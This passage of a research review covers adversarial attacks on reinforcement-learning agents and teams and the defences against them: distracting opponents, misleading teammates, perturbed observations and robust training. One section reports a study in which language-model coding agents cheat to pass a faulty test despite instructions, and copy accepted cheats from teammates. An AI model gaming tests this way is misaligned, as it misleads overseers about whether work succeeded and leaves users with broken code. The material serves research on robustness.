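The normal blocker won more often when the runner couldn't see it, as one would expect if the runner has to dodge. The adversarial opponent almost always lost when the runner couldn't see it, so it had been winning almost entirely by distracting the runner rather than blocking it. The other games showed a similar trend.

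Distraction was less reliable when the opponent had to stay upright. In Sumo Humans, the opponent learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over while trying to tackle it in 88% of matches, but against two other victims it won only 62% and 45% of matches, less than normal opponents did. The attack was much weaker in Sumo Ants. Gleave and colleagues attribute this to the opponent having fewer joint positions to vary, 15 instead of 24. Four-legged robots are probably also harder to topple, so the comparison can't separate the two explanations.

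### Misleading a cooperative team

These games are zero-sum, so the opponent gains whatever the victim loses. In a cooperative team, the same kind of distraction can hurt the whole group. *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) replaced one member of a trained team with an adversary while the others kept their policies. "Minority influence" is a term from social psychology for a few people swaying a larger group. The adversary learned to push its teammates towards actions that were bad in combination, which can do more damage than disturbing each teammate separately.

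The attack did more damage than four other methods, including that of Gleave and colleagues, in 10 of 12 simulated tasks. Half of the tasks were StarCraft battles, and in the other half several agents each controlled some joints of a single robot. In a battle of 10 units against 11, the adversary's teammates split into two groups, and one group met the full enemy force before the other arrived. They also stopped concentrating their fire on one enemy at a time.

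Scattered fire can increase the damage a team takes, even if every agent shoots just as often. In an invented battle, four agents fight two enemies with 8 points of health each. Each agent deals 1 point of damage per step, and so does each living enemy. If the agents all shoot the same enemy first, it dies after two steps and the other after four, so the team takes 6 points of damage. If they split their fire evenly, both enemies survive until the fourth step and the team takes 8.

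Li and colleagues also tested the method on ten small wheeled robots that had learned to gather in one place. They scored each attack by the distances between the robots, which an adversary can increase by driving away. Under the other methods, the adversary drove away and its teammates gathered as usual. Under the new method, it also drew one teammate away, though the other eight gathered normally in the example they show. The new method scored significantly higher than any other over ten real trials each.

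Jaques and colleagues had encouraged cooperation by rewarding agents for mutual information between their actions and their teammates' actions. Giving an adversary this kind of reward often made its attack weaker than giving it no influence reward at all, and the attack grew weaker as the weight on the reward rose. Li and colleagues suggest that the adversary could earn the reward by fitting its own actions to what its teammates were going to do anyway. Mutual information was therefore an unreliable measure of both harmful and helpful influence.

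### When teammates see different things

Distraction works through what agents observe, so researchers can test this by altering the observations directly. In *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2025) added small errors to agents' observations in 22 foraging, warehouse and StarCraft tasks. They chose the errors to make each agent's observations harder to predict from those of the other agents, without using any information about the agents' policies, actions or rewards.

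Errors can harm a team more when its agents disagree. Suppose three agents must meet at one apple, and each sees the apple's position correctly 90% of the time. All three reach it together only 73% of the time if their errors are independent, compared with 90% if they always share the same error.

The foraging results fit this reasoning. Some tasks require all agents to collect the food together, and others use the same map without that rule. The table shows how much longer episodes became when the errors could change any observed number by up to 0.25.

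| Map | Every agent needed | Ordinary rule |
|---|---|---|
| 8 by 8, whole map visible | +189% | +76% |
| 8 by 8, limited view | +152% | +44% |
| 10 by 10, whole map visible | +42% | +29% |
| 10 by 10, limited view | +69% | +21% |

Episodes grew longer in every case, especially where all the agents had to act together. With larger errors, the increase reached 286% on an ordinary map. Andam and colleagues point out that a delay can be harmful even if the team eventually finishes.

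However, the experiments don't fully separate the effects of disagreement from those of ordinary error. The chosen errors often did more damage than random noise, but random noise also gives each agent different information. A cleaner test would compare errors that are identical for all agents with errors of the same size that differ between agents. Andam and colleagues left defences to future work.

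### A cheat that others copy

Language-model agents can disrupt a team simply by setting a bad example. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The agents had instructions not to bypass tests or write special code for test inputs, and to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent counted as cheating if it broke these rules to make the faulty test pass.

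No model's weights changed during the 17 preregistered experiments, which covered 20,111 agents, so the influence occurred at run time and not through reinforcement learning. Agents influenced one another through text, mainly a shared file of their teammates' code, usually labelled as accepted or rejected.

Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. Once a teammate's accepted cheat appeared in the file, 94% of the agents that saw it also cheated, compared with 4% of agents that saw only honest work. The first cheater helped its teammates as measured by the automatic check, because their code now passed, but harmed whoever wanted working code.

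An accepted cheat supplies a method and suggests that cheating is allowed, and both seem to matter. When Vaid showed lone agents a working cheat with no source or label, the number that cheated rose from 4 to 12 out of 60. In another experiment, 30 of 68 agents cheated after receiving no example, only a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Adding a line to the file saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Even when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents that then saw them cheated.

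Most of these experiments used one model, gpt-5.6-luna, and other models reacted differently. With gpt-4.1, 9% of agents cheated when the file contained no cheat, and 86% cheated when it contained one accepted cheat. With gpt-5.6-terra, the shares were 17% and 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the previous code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent in each network cheated in every round. On one problem, the share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. This comparison is weaker causal evidence than the experiments with planted files, because conditions that lead one agent to cheat may also lead its neighbours to cheat. On a second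 problem, no agents copied the planted cheater.

Honest agents also influenced others. With one cheater in an unlabelled file, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody objected, 12 cheated after one warning in the team chat, and 2 cheated after two warnings. In the networks, warnings kept the cheating rate at 12% instead of 30%. But when the file labelled the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning.

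Agents that had seen an accepted cheat also cheated more often on a new problem with an empty file, but mainly within the same conversation. When the conversation continued, 70% of them cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only the earlier agent's notes, the corresponding rates were 39% and 32%.

### Worst cases and ordinary interference

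An adversarial policy proves that a bad outcome is possible, but not that it is likely to happen by accident. Gleave and colleagues tested whether strange behaviour alone could beat the victims, using opponents that moved at random or lay limp. These opponents won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and the sumo contests. In Kick and Defend, they won up to half the games against some victims, which suggests that even an ordinary malfunction could make an agent's opponent lose there.

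Much interference is also unintended, as when an assistant closes off a hallway while helping its user. A search for the most damaging behaviour may never cover the mistakes agents commonly make. Good results in a worst-case test can therefore give false confidence about everyday faults, especially if those faults affect agents differently.

*Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared random and worst-case disturbances in 82,620 experiments with simulated robot hands, drones, traffic lights and power grids. Teams that cooperated better under normal conditions also tended to cope better with mild disturbances, but this relationship weakened as the disturbances became more damaging. Coping with faulty actions didn't reliably predict coping with faulty observations, and coping with a large disturbance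 to one agent didn't reliably predict coping with small disturbances to all agents.

A team can fail even when no agent malfunctions. In *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026) look for starting positions in which agents with a shared reward expect very different returns. If one agent expects 100 points and its partner expects 20, they probably disagree about what will happen next. In most of their tests, starting from such positions revealed more low-scoring episodes than starting from positions chosen at random or by a standard search method. But a low score doesn't prove that the agents failed to coordinate, since one of them may simply have acted badly.

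### What protection costs

Training against a disruptive opponent can make an agent worse at the normal game. When Gleave and colleagues retrained the runner against only the adversarial opponent, that opponent's win rate fell to about 10%, but the runner lost its ability to play against the normal blocker. Training against both opponents worked better, though the normal blocker still won 57% of games, about nine percentage points more than before retraining.

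New adversaries beat both retrained runners at least as often as the original adversary had won, but they did it by lying down and tripping the runner. Retraining had apparently made the runners resistant to distraction, so the new adversaries blocked them instead. *Imitating Opponent to Win* (2022) later reported that retraining against stronger adversaries also protected victims from adversaries trained by other methods.

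Agents in a cooperative team can become too reluctant to rely on one another if they train with too many faults. Suppose a plan that needs both agents earns 10 points if neither fails and 0 if either does, while a cautious plan always earns 6. If faults occur in 5% of episodes, the joint plan averages 9.5 points. A team that trained with a fault in every episode would learn the cautious plan and average 3.5 points less.

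Mguni, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction*, try to avoid this by making faults selective. During training, a separate agent decides when a team member malfunctions and receives a penalty each time, so it learns to cause only faults that hurt the team by more than the penalty. In a traffic game, this agent concentrated faults at junctions, entrances and exits. Training this way improved final performance by up to 116.7% in StarCraft and 44.6% in a foraging game. Setting the penalty too low brings back constant faults and excessive caution, while setting it too high leaves the team unprepared for smaller faults.

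Agents can also try to work out which teammate is unreliable. Suppose an agent knows that one of its three teammates is faulty, and that a faulty teammate leaves its position on half of steps while a reliable one leaves on a tenth. If the agent considers only one teammate's moves, the chance that this teammate is faulty rises from 33% to 71% after it leaves once, and to 93% after it leaves twice in a row. The agent can then stop relying on that teammate and keep cooperating with the other two.

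In *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) trained teams to form such beliefs. In one StarCraft battle, an adversary drew two members of a less protected team away from the fight, leaving the third to face three enemies alone. Teams with the new defence kept fighting together. In all three games tested, they earned close to the maximum possible reward under attack and did about as well as ordinary teams when no agent was hostile. The defence assumes a single adversary that stays the same throughout an episode. It is proven to do at least as well as treating every agent as a possible adversary, but only in the long run. In a short battle, the adversary may do its damage before the agents have enough evidence against it. *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (2026)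 proposes a way to learn a defence without identifying the adversary.

When agents train for a cooperative game against an adversary, the adversary can always ruin the result by refusing to do its part. Its partner learns nothing from that because no response would help. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025) therefore restrict the adversary to behaviour that would be the best response to some possible partner in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*. Within that limit, they use opponent shaping to steer the adversary towards behaviour that exposes its partner's weaknesses.

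A simple game shows the benefit and drawback of this restriction. Two agents earn 1 point if they choose the same one of two meeting places and nothing if they don't. The second agent can also stay away, which loses the pair a point. An adversary playing the second agent always stays away if it is unrestricted. Under the restriction, it goes to whichever place its partner visits less, so the partner learns to visit both equally. The partner then averages 0.5 points with any agent that turns up, whereas a pair that always met at the same place would earn 1.

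Free-riders pose a similar problem in groups with mixed motives. *Learning to Contest* (2026) compared training against a fixed exploiter with training against one that kept learning. An exploiter could gain much less from a group trained against the learning one. A lone free-rider was the hardest case, since with two or more there was less cooperation left to exploit.

Protecting a team from disruption doesn't always reduce its normal performance. Li, Mao and colleagues adjusted only general training settings, such as learning rates, and improved cooperation by 53% on average, performance under disturbance by 35% and recovery afterwards by 60%. They chose the best settings for each task using these same three measures, so the gains may be smaller in new conditions.
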